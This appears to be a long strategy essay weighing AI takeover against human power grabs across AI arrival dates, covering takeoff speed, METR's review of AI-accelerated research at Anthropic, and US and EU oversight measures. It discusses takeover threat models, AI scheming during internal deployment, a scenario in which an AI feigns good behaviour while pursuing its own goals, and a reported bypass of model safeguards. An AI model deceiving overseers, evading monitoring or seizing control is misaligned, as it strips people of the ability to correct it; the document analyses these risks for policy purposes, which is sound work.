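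The rule also holds for equal proportional cuts instead of equal percentage-point cuts, the comparison MacAskill (2026) prefers in *Supplement*, but the gaps become much wider. With the middle row of the table and Taylor's c, halving the danger of AI takeover in 2027 is worth 1.7 times as much as halving the danger of power concentration. In 2045, halving the danger of power concentration is worth three times as much as halving the danger of AI takeover. The choice of comparison matters because it is often easier to cut a large risk by a point than a small one.

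The worlds people save may also be worse than average. In MacAskill's example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and would achieve 19% of the best possible value if it survived. A badly run world has a 38% risk and would achieve only 1%. If somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so the expected value of the future they saved is 1.9% of the best possible value, rather than the average of 10%.

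In the same way, a world careless enough to lose control of its AI may also be careless enough to let a president use it to seize power. Lowering p by a point would then be worth less than the rule implies. MacAskill sees no strong reason for a similar discount on work that improves surviving futures in general. Coups may be an exception, because a country whose institutions can't stop a coup probably supervises its AI companies badly too. Applying the discount to only one of the dangers would be a mistake.

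MacAskill also gives an argument in the opposite direction. If computers can do far more with each calculation than people now realize, AI could become dangerous more quickly, but the future could also be much more valuable, so preventing a takeover would save a better world than average. He finds this argument less convincing but calls the question debatable.

This need not conflict with MacAskill's broader view that improving the future deserves about as much attention as surviving. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe and would then achieve 10% of the best possible value. Adding a percentage point to the 10% is worth eight times as much as adding one to the 80%. But reducing the danger of power concentration by a point adds less than a point to the value of the future, only about 0.28 with Taylor's numbers for 2027,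 because many other things can still go wrong. MacAskill's case for improving the future rests on fixing all of its shortcomings, and power concentration is just one of them.

### What the authors advise

Taylor and MacAskill estimate that the future is worth about 30 to 50% more if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027. If someone trying to prevent an AI takeover could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case, they should therefore focus on the 2027 case only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

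They find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this condition. Detailed plans for using existing safety techniques are especially valuable in that case.

Funders are less likely to meet it, so the authors advise them to focus closer to 2035. On a longer timeline, funders may have a period when they can hire human-level AI researchers. Once an AI can do a job, a funder can pay for as many equally skilled copies as the budget allows, without recruiting anyone.

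The money and staff available for AI safety could also grow in the meantime. The effective altruism community, which has supplied much of both, has historically grown by about 10 to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be two to six times larger by the end of 2035 than at the end of 2027. By 2045 they would be between five and 56 times larger, although the movement may lose its momentum or its values over such a long period. Governments would probably be spending more by then too, so each extra dollar might achieve less.

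The paper's tentative advice to aim work with trajectory impact at the later dates is hard to reconcile with Taylor's numbers when that work is preventing coups in the United States. With the assumed takeover risks, halving the chance that a dominant United States suffers a coup would be worth about 1.7% of the best achievable future in the 2027 case, 0.8% in 2035 and 0.2% in 2045. The benefit shrinks because most of the danger at the later dates comes through China, where an American law requiring several officials to approve military orders has no effect.

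But nobody is likely to halve that risk in the next year. MacAskill thinks work in neglected areas like this one looks better if advanced AI is at least three years away. Cutting the US risk by a little over a fifth in the 2027 case would do as much good as halving it in the 2035 case. A group that can get safeguards into government contracts quickly might manage that, while one that plans to train a new generation of lawyers should aim for 2035. People who want to reduce the danger in 2045 probably need to influence China or affect which country leads.

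Taylor and MacAskill recommend starting some long-timeline projects now rather than waiting for a better forecast, such as recruiting students or helping candidates win junior offices that could lead to more powerful ones. They also see more value in supporting an AI safety field in China if timelines are long, partly because the field would take so long to build.

### How easily the estimates could flip

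Taylor and MacAskill warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise "on a different day", could easily have made 2027 the most valuable date. They first expected the longest timelines to come out best, because a short one seemed so chaotic, but changed their minds after considering how much more likely China is to lead later. They think the numbers matter less than the basic point that people should consider what happens after they prevent an AI takeover.

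Most of the differences between the dates come from a few rough guesses, so their warning is justified. Taylor calls the estimates for other catastrophes, values and reflection "illegible guesses". If the 2027 future had the same chances of good values and good reflection as the 2035 future, Taylor's estimate for 2035 would be only 4% higher than for 2027, and MacAskill's only 6% higher. Taylor and MacAskill name extreme power concentration as the main reason a 2027 future would be worth less, but their separate estimate of that danger accounts for little of the gap, unless the danger also explains much of the difference in values and reflection.

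The estimates also leave out how likely each date is. Taylor gives 2035 an advantage of about 1.3 to one over 2027, so anyone who thinks arrival around 2027 is more than 1.3 times as likely as arrival around 2035 would expect a given cut in takeover risk to do more good in the 2027 case. Changes in forecasts since January could easily have shifted someone's odds between the two dates by more than that.

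## Whether early arrival means fast takeoff and a decisive lead

People who worry about misaligned AI on short timelines and people who worry about a human power grab both tend to expect early automation of AI research to cause a sudden jump in ability that leaves one developer far ahead. If ability grew gradually instead, a trusted older model could keep checking each new one. Rivals that were not far behind would have AI good enough to expose or resist an attempt to seize power.

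### Why early arrival would probably bring a fast takeoff

AI systems could speed up their own development by writing better software, designing better chips, or helping to build more chip factories. Each of these gives the developer more or better AI labour to use on the next improvement.

Better software is by far the quickest of these. A new training method runs on chips the company already owns, but a new chip design has to go through a factory, and a new factory takes years to build. Software research also suits AI because most of it happens on a computer and tests often show quickly whether an idea worked. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that, across science, AI labour should speed up subjects that advance through reasoning or simulation much more than subjects that need slow, expensive experiments. So companies will probably automate software research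 while people still run the chip factories.

Software already accounted for most AI progress before any of this. According to the same paper, the computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms had the effect of another threefold increase each year, and improvements made after the main training run added roughly another threefold. That is a little over two doublings a year from computing power and a little over three from software.

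But automating software research doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating, because the easy ideas run out. Suppose automated researchers double the quality of their software in 12 months, which doubles the amount of research they can do. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next takes 9 months and the one after about 7, and progress speeds up until it nears some limit. If each takes 2.5 times as much, the next takes 15 months and the one after almost 19, so progress slows even though AI is doing all the work.

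How hard improvements are to find also affects the timeline. If they are easy to find, AI systems will reach the level of human researchers sooner, and there will probably be plenty of easy improvements left when they do. If AI doesn't reach that level until 2045, the most likely reason is that improvements were hard to find, and they would probably remain so. Early arrival is therefore evidence for a fast takeoff but does not cause it. The evidence would be weaker if AI arrived early only because companies spent enormous sums on chips, since further progress might then need even more chips.

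Late arrival could arguably bring the bigger jump in AI capabilities. The world will have far more chips in 2045, so companies could run many more AI researchers as soon as they had a good one. This would matter most if a single missing idea had held AI back while chips accumulated. It would not apply if a shortage of chips had caused the delay, because companies would have no surplus to use.

### How much computing power limits the speed

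AI systems that do research need chips to run their experiments as well as to think, so making researchers more productive doesn't speed up progress by the same factor. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher whose conclusions some colleagues dispute, estimated the productivity gain at Anthropic, where contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model implies that their total output rose by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. Kwa thinks 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate, because AI can write wordy code and people use it to write code they barely need.

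To get from researchers' output to the overall pace of progress, Kwa borrows a rough formula from Greenblatt:

speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

With computing power unchanged, a labour speed-up of 2.83 makes progress 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. To fit a year's progress into a month, progress has to be 12 times as fast, which requires research labour about 90 times as effective as it was before AI. That seems out of reach for human staff, but a company can copy its AI researchers and run them day and night. The formula may fail so far from present conditions, but it suggests that a very fast takeoff needs far more than AI that can replace the current staff.

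Kwa doesn't find this reassuring. Computing power is tripling every year, which alone makes research about 1.6 times as fast. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, progress would be about five times as fast.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence that AI has started to speed up its own development is METR's November assessment of Anthropic. A small team worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave the team benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and internal surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees.

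Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). The evidence METR relied on most is largely secret. The evidence it could publish centers on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Employees said that AI mostly assists human researchers for now, though METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

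The cause of a speed-up in AI progress matters more for takeoff than its size, because a new method may speed up progress only once, while AI that improves AI could keep doing so. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability by April. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and look more like a new method. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but now attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

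The 1.9 figure is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic may have sped up more than its rivals, or its growth may look faster than the whole field's because it was catching up with better models elsewhere. Naam's objection about well-specified tests also applies here, and Infobae adds that progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison.

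The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models finished training between July and October, and these are part of the evidence for a lasting speed-up. In informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

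Outsiders can't check most of the rest. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid speeding up other developers. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but said it was the right call. That's a reasonable defence, since publishing the details could speed up the race. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the argument.

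If the pace stayed doubled, ten years of progress would take five, which is not a fast takeoff. More worryingly, METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. METR isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July, though METR agreed with Anthropic that those models posed little catastrophic risk. If a company and its reviewers can disagree in November about whether a warning was due in July, they could easily miss the start of a takeoff that lasts only months.

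### Why takeoff could still take years

In August the AI Futures Project added to its model the time a company needs to retrain its AI before it can use a better algorithm. Its forecasters had left this delay out, and including it made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model. For example, if AI researchers find a year's worth of improvements in two weeks but the next training run takes three months, the AI doing the research is no better until that run finishes.

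Retraining doesn't set a firm minimum, though. Companies can use shorter training runs, and some improvements, such as better tools and prompts, don't need a new model at all. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training a month or two apart. (Each run may have lasted longer than that, since a company can train several models at once.)

Two of the forecasters also adjusted the model's output by hand. Lifland made takeoff faster, because the model leaves out automated chip design, chip production and the wider economy. In a quarter of the simulations, Halstead set a minimum of six months between automated coding and AI that matches top human experts at nearly all mental tasks, to allow for unforeseen delays. The delay from retraining also mostly rules out the very shortest takeoffs. Halstead capped many of the longest takeoffs at ten, five or two years, since AI that could build chip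 factories would make longer ones unlikely.

Ajeya Cotra, also at METR, clarifies the disagreement about speed by holding the date fixed. In a post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robotics. Cotra then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year.

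On the fast view, improvements in software alone produce vastly superhuman AI within months. Physical technology hardly changes during that time, then makes centuries of progress in months or less. On the slow view, AI can improve itself explosively only after machines take over the whole supply chain, including the chip factories. That takes longer, and people outside the AI companies would see it happening, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. Cotra thinks many people who aren't worried about extinction expect neither, and believe automated science would speed up progress only modestly or just stop it from slowing down.

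People with any of these views can agree on a 2028 arrival date and still disagree about whether AI could take over or one country could dominate the rest. But Cotra notes that someone who expects a slower takeoff should probably also expect automated science to arrive later.

Different definitions of AGI can hide this link. Cotra thinks people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a less capable kind of AI, which makes the takeoff afterward look longer. "AGI in 2027 and then a slow takeoff" could describe the same future as "automated research in 2029 and then a fast one".

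### How large the leads are

In August the AI Futures Project cited an analysis that put Chinese models about four months behind American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters thought the real gap was probably bigger, because a four-month gap would have meant that China already had a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which seemed false to them. In November Ahmed warned of a gap of up to nine months. The strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, are mostly Chinese, so they trail by a similar amount.

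The leading American companies are much closer to one another on public benchmarks. It is harder to know how close they are internally, because METR has assessed this kind of acceleration only at Anthropic, and a company's best model may be unreleased. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher by March 2028, but we can infer little from that about what OpenAI has now.

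How much a four-month lead matters depends on how fast the leader is moving. At a steady pace, it amounts to four months of progress, and many users would barely notice the difference. At the doubled pace METR estimates, it amounts to eight months of progress at the old rate. If the leader automates research and then makes a year's progress every month, it will be four years of progress ahead when the second company automates research four months later.

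GPT-2 and GPT-4 came out roughly four years apart. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the best language models of 2019 were barely coherent, while those of early 2023 could answer questions fluently and had more general knowledge than any living person. A year of progress in a month would be extremely fast, but it is within the range that people take seriously. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, many years of progress happen in months.

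If both companies then kept up that pace, the second would stay four months behind, which would amount to four years of progress. A follower with fewer chips would fall further behind, because chips run both the AI researchers and their experiments. The AI Futures Project estimates that China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, though it isn't sure. That small share could matter more than being a few months behind on a benchmark.

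A developer could also lose its lead if a rival stole its model. The AI Futures Project's forecasters don't think Anthropic or OpenAI has secured its systems against today's AI agents. A thief would get years of progress at once, but would still need enough chips to use the model well.

Even a four-year lead in AI might not be decisive. Dominating a nuclear-armed rival would probably take new weapons or some way to disable the rival's existing ones, which means turning advances in software into physical technology. Cotra thinks a six-month lead would probably be enough if it became a lead of centuries in weapons technology. But if new weapons still took years to test and build, the rival would have time to copy them, threaten war or make a deal. So the case for a decisive lead depends on software improving very quickly and on factories and laboratories keeping up.

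### When speed and concentration come apart

The speed of takeoff doesn't by itself determine whether one developer ends up with power or several share it. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), builds scenarios around whether automated research brings rapid growth in ability or progress levels off, and whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete. The scenarios are fictional and carry no probabilities, but they show how different rates of progress can combine with different distributions of power.

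In the "Big AI" scenario, AI agents are very useful but still can't come up with promising research ideas by themselves. There is no takeoff, yet five American companies come to control the tools that most offices depend on. In one ending, the three that still operate in Europe hint that they will leave unless the European Union relaxes its rules, then start suspending their services when it refuses. The companies have this power because chips are expensive, customers can't easily switch, and large open models are banned.

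In the "Take-off" scenario, AI agents triple the pace of research at the leading American company and at a Chinese rival. The American company releases an open model that is five months out of date, and two days later the Chinese company publishes competing models. Strong AI spreads around the world while both companies race ahead in private. Researchers who suspect that the AI is only pretending to behave are demoted or get bad reviews. In one ending, the AI turns out to have been pursuing its own goals.

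Putting the two questions together gives a rough guide to which danger is greater:

| | One or a few actors control the best AI | Many actors have comparable AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | Both dangers are high, and which one happens depends largely on whether the AI obeys | AI takeover is the larger danger |
| **Gradual progress** | A human power grab is the larger danger | Neither is likely soon, and crime and cyberattacks are more pressing |

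Fast progress with many competitors favors an AI takeover because nobody wants to stop for safety checks while rivals move ahead. Rivals with similar AI can still resist a would-be dictator, but much less effectively if nobody's AI is trustworthy. With gradual progress, developers have more time to fix alignment, so a company or government that controls the best AI is more likely to have systems that obey it. It can also make others depend on those systems without staging anything as visible as a coup.

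If few people control the best AI and progress is fast, mistakes or misconduct by very few people could be enough to cause a disaster. In CFG's "Arms race" scenario, only 200 trusted employees and officials know about a secret American AI project. Few people would therefore be in a position to notice if its AI were misaligned, or to object if someone used an obedient AI to seize power.

When AI progress is fast, competitors who are close together may not stay close for long, because a gap of a few months can grow into one of several years. The gap can also close. In CFG's "Arms race" scenario, China steals the leading American company's models, catches up completely by June 2027, and then falls somewhat behind again because its infrastructure is weaker.

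The usual argument for prioritizing the risk of misaligned AI when timelines are short therefore fits a fast takeoff much better than a slow one. Someone who expects AI to automate research in 2027, but thinks chip supply and retraining will then stretch takeoff over several years, should give power grabs more weight than that argument implies. Power grabs deserve still more weight if a handful of companies keep most of the chips.

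## Whether institutions can be ready in time

If progress could jump within months of AI research being automated, safeguards have to be working before the research is automated. The end of 2027 is about 13 months away, the end of 2035 nine years and the end of 2045 nineteen. The table lists the lead times of some real measures, counted from the first formal proposal, or from signature for voluntary pledges.

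| Measure | Example | Lead time | Danger it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency executive order | US export controls on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Hours | Misused or misaligned AI |
| Government testing | US order on early access to models, June 2026 | About 2 months | Misused AI, mainly for hacking |
| Company rules and audits | White House Accord, September 2026 | 3 to 4 months to the first deadlines | Misaligned and misused AI |
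| Court rulings | Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon, March 2026 | 17 days for a temporary order, about 6 months for a ruling, then appeals | Human power grabs |
| Legislation | EU AI Act, proposed April 2021 | 39 months to enter into force, 63 until regulators could fine developers of general-purpose models | Both, but not military AI |
| Treaty | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 5 years from the start of talks | Both |
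| Verification of chips | None yet at scale | Probably years | Both |

These are single cases, and the quick measures are mostly weak. But a president or a company acting alone can adopt a measure within months, while measures that need a legislature, several governments or new hardware usually take years. Anyone who expects automated AI research in 2027 has to rely mostly on the measures in the top half of the table, which do little to stop a human power grab.

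### Company rules and audits

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which now takes part as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

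The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some with the White House on 3 December, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The target for the board committees is softer. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have them meet by the same date.

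Four months from signature to standards is fast, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. METR took about 11 weeks to assess the pace of research at Anthropic, which was cooperating. An auditor who started on 1 January and worked at that speed would finish in the second half of March, with a report on the winter's models. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, so a company could pick an undemanding auditor or method. The whole accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

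The accord does much less to prevent power grabs. An auditor might catch a hidden loyalty, but none of the four layers limits who inside a company may use its strongest models, or for what purposes. The board committee is the most likely check on a chief executive, and it will be weakest where the chief executive controls most of the shareholder votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

### Government testing

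The US government was testing AI models before the accord. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test their models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Going from two companies to five took about two years, even though nobody had to pass a law.

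An executive order dated 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), then sped things up by giving agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order says that nothing in the section on the framework authorizes mandatory licensing.

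The agencies more or less kept to the schedule. The framework was reportedly completed in early August, but the administration declined to publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). In mid-October, outsiders still didn't know which models it covers, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

A bigger gap is that the review starts when a company plans to release a model, so if the company keeps its best model for its own researchers, there may be nothing to review. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to be used first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them. They worry that an AI secretly pursuing its own goals could be put to work on the next model, or that a company could build up enormous power without outsiders noticing. They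 recommend testing models for scheming before internal use, written rules on who may use them, boards to oversee that use, and confidential reports to government.

A company could adopt most of these in a few months, so they are among the best measures available on a 2027 timeline. Some may not need new laws to back them up. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed or proposed laws in the United States and the European Union and found that, in most, "deploy" could be read to include a company's own use of a model. If the courts accepted that reading, a regulator who adopted it would save years.

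Executive measures can also be revoked as quickly as they are introduced. Trump revoked a mandatory Biden-era review of AI models on his first day back in office in January 2025. Seventeen months later he signed an order for a similarly structured but voluntary review, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

### Legislation in Washington and Brussels

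The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) counts more than 1,800 AI bills in 46 state legislatures by July, and lists Colorado, California, New York and Texas among the states that have passed risk-based laws. Trump has issued orders intended to limit what states can pass. States can move faster than Congress, but they cannot regulate how the Pentagon uses AI.

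*The Great American AI Act* (2026) is a discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, dated the same day as Trump's June order. It would treat a developer's precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The principle is sensible but very hard to apply to AI takeover, because informed people's estimates of its probability differ by a factor of ten or more. S. 3952, a Senate bill, would set up voluntary standards and testing tools. Another Senate bill, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions in passing, concerns incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Such reporting could help against both misaligned AI and a human power grab, because people outside the executive branch would learn when military AI misbehaves.

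Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when this Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors have to start again. The administration's plans are no quicker. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days to report on AI risks, so its deadline falls in 2027. Its questions include whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents. If Congress waited for the report, passed a law by the summer and gave companies six months to comply, the duty would begin around the end of 2027.

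The European Union has the most developed AI law, and its history is a fair guide to how long careful legislation takes. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It entered into force in August 2024, its rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine those models' developers in August 2026. Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

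If the Commission proposed a second law this month, written for AI that automates research, and it moved at the same speed as the first, regulators could issue fines under it from about March 2032. That is more than four years too late for the 2027 case and more than three years early for the 2035 case.

Even the existing law has two gaps. It doesn't cover AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes, which is the AI a head of state would most want for a coup. Enforcing it also requires access to the models, which regulators may not get. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic offered the EU access to its Mythos model in early June after weeks of negotiation, and a US order took it away days later.

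### Treaties and checks on chips

A treaty would take longer still. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on a nuclear test ban in October 1958, but they couldn't agree on how many inspections would be needed to catch cheating on underground tests. In July 1963 they left underground tests out and negotiated a narrower treaty in under two weeks. It was in force by October. So governments can move very quickly once they set aside the hard question, but in this case they did that only after almost five years and the Cuban missile crisis.

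For AI, the hard question is how one country could check what another is doing with its chips. No agreement yet relies on hardware that does this. Computing power is growing so fast that new hardware would spread quickly. If the world's total kept tripling every year, and every new AI chip carried a verification device from some date on, two-thirds of all computing power would have one after a year and eight-ninths after two. But the ninth without one would be as much computing power as the whole world had at the start. Someone would also have to design the device and get rival governments to trust it, so the rollout may not start for years.

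Diplomacy is at an earlier stage than that. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, and Chatham House describes the Trump administration as preferring deals with individual countries to agreements that include everyone. A serious treaty before the end of 2027 would probably need a disaster first. By 2035 it is quite possible without one. (Some people want to use the quicker measures to buy time for the slower ones, by delaying advanced AI itself.)

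### The government as protector and threat

Governments are a main defense against misaligned AI, because only they can order a company to switch off a model, search a data center or send the army to protect a power station. But a president could use the same powers to stay in office illegally. Measures against AI takeover therefore tend to give the executive more power, and measures against a power grab mostly have to limit it. Expanding executive power is also much faster, because a president can sign an order alone, while a binding limit requires a legislature or a court.

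Boaz Barak, writing on Windows on Theory, thinks the US legislature and courts have been much slower than the executive to adapt to AI, so they may not be able to check an executive that "moves at AI speed". He adds that the laws meant to restrain government don't anticipate what AI makes easy, such as identifying anonymous people or automatically making high-stakes decisions about millions of citizens. He gives the example of a data center full of AI tax agents, which wouldn't leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government told them to go after its political opponents.

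Anthropic has been in two disputes with the US government in 2026, and both sides have a reasonable case in each.

### The Pentagon and limits on use

The Pentagon started using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September it insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, which The Vanguard USA summarizes, the company gave up all its restrictions except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

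On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) traces what followed. The Pentagon designated the company under two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. A California judge blocked one designation 17 days later and struck it down on 27 August, finding that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation.

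The government argues that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should decide what the military does. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the Pentagon feared that the company might change the model to block tasks the contract allowed. Two of the three appeals judges thought this fear reasonable. They said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

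Anthropic argues that today's models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans violates their rights. It also says that Congress wrote the supply-chain law for hostile foreign actors, and that the Pentagon was punishing the company for its statements about AI safety. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

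Both worries are about illegitimate power. A company that can secretly decide what an army's AI will do resembles the corporate plotter in Forethought's coup report. A military that can buy AI with no limits beyond its own reading of the law no longer faces one of the checks the same report wanted suppliers to provide. Barak sides with neither and thinks the democratic process, rather than AI companies, should decide how government uses AI and who oversees it. Congress could settle both disputed limits with a short law, but it hasn't.

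Meanwhile, the check that AI suppliers can place on the government is failing, much as Forethought predicted it would if one company held out alone. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. According to Chatham House, a national security directive on 5 June required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products. Anthropic could afford to lose its contract, which was worth up to $200 million when the company's annualized revenue was about $47 billion. It is a more serious threat to be labeled a security risk and have contractors barred from using its products in their defense work, and other companies will have noticed that threat.

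### The June export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards against its use for hacking, and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to selected organizations. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

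The government was acting on a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. If those fail, criminals could use a model that is very good at hacking. Officials said they had tried persuasion first. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one said the administration had asked Anthropic to hold back the models. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) reports that another called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

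Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the bypass exposed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. It argues that no developer can make safeguards that nobody can bypass, so requiring this of everyone would halt all new releases. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to suspend access, but it wanted a law setting out when and how officials may use it. Someone close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

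The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw the department's letter for Reuters, report that the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that an official on the new task force has since said the government would probably use them again on a company that doesn't "cooperate".

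This episode is partly encouraging for anyone worried about misaligned AI on a short timeline, because the US government took a leading model off the market in an evening without a new law. But this only stopped customers from using the model. Anthropic's American researchers could have kept using it internally, where a takeover attempt would probably begin. The episode is close to a worst case for anyone worried about a power grab, because an executive branch with no published criteria, no court order and no duty to tell Congress showed that it could shut down a company's main product. A president could use the same power to threaten a company into helping with something illegal, or to take strong AI away from rivals and the press.

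The legal basis for this is doubtful. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the administration couldn't create a mandatory licensing system without authority from Congress and that the courts would quickly block an attempt. But Anthropic negotiated instead of challenging the export controls in court, and had its models back in 19 days. Companies in a race can't easily wait six months for a ruling, which is another way a fast timeline weakens the courts.

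The Atlantic Council suggests fixes that would help against both dangers. Congress would publish the criteria for restricting a model and require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, which its committees would see within 48 hours. The executive could still issue emergency orders, but they would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing them. CAISI would do the safety reviews, and the Commerce Department's export-control office could act only on CAISI's written findings. The Atlantic Council thinks the administration could publish criteria right away, but that only a law would also bind the next president.

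### Preparation that later AI can't do

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that concentrating on alignment would be enough for only some problems, even if aligned superintelligence arrives soon and could perhaps design better institutions than people can. They think AI that can replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade or less, and that people and their institutions would not speed up to match.

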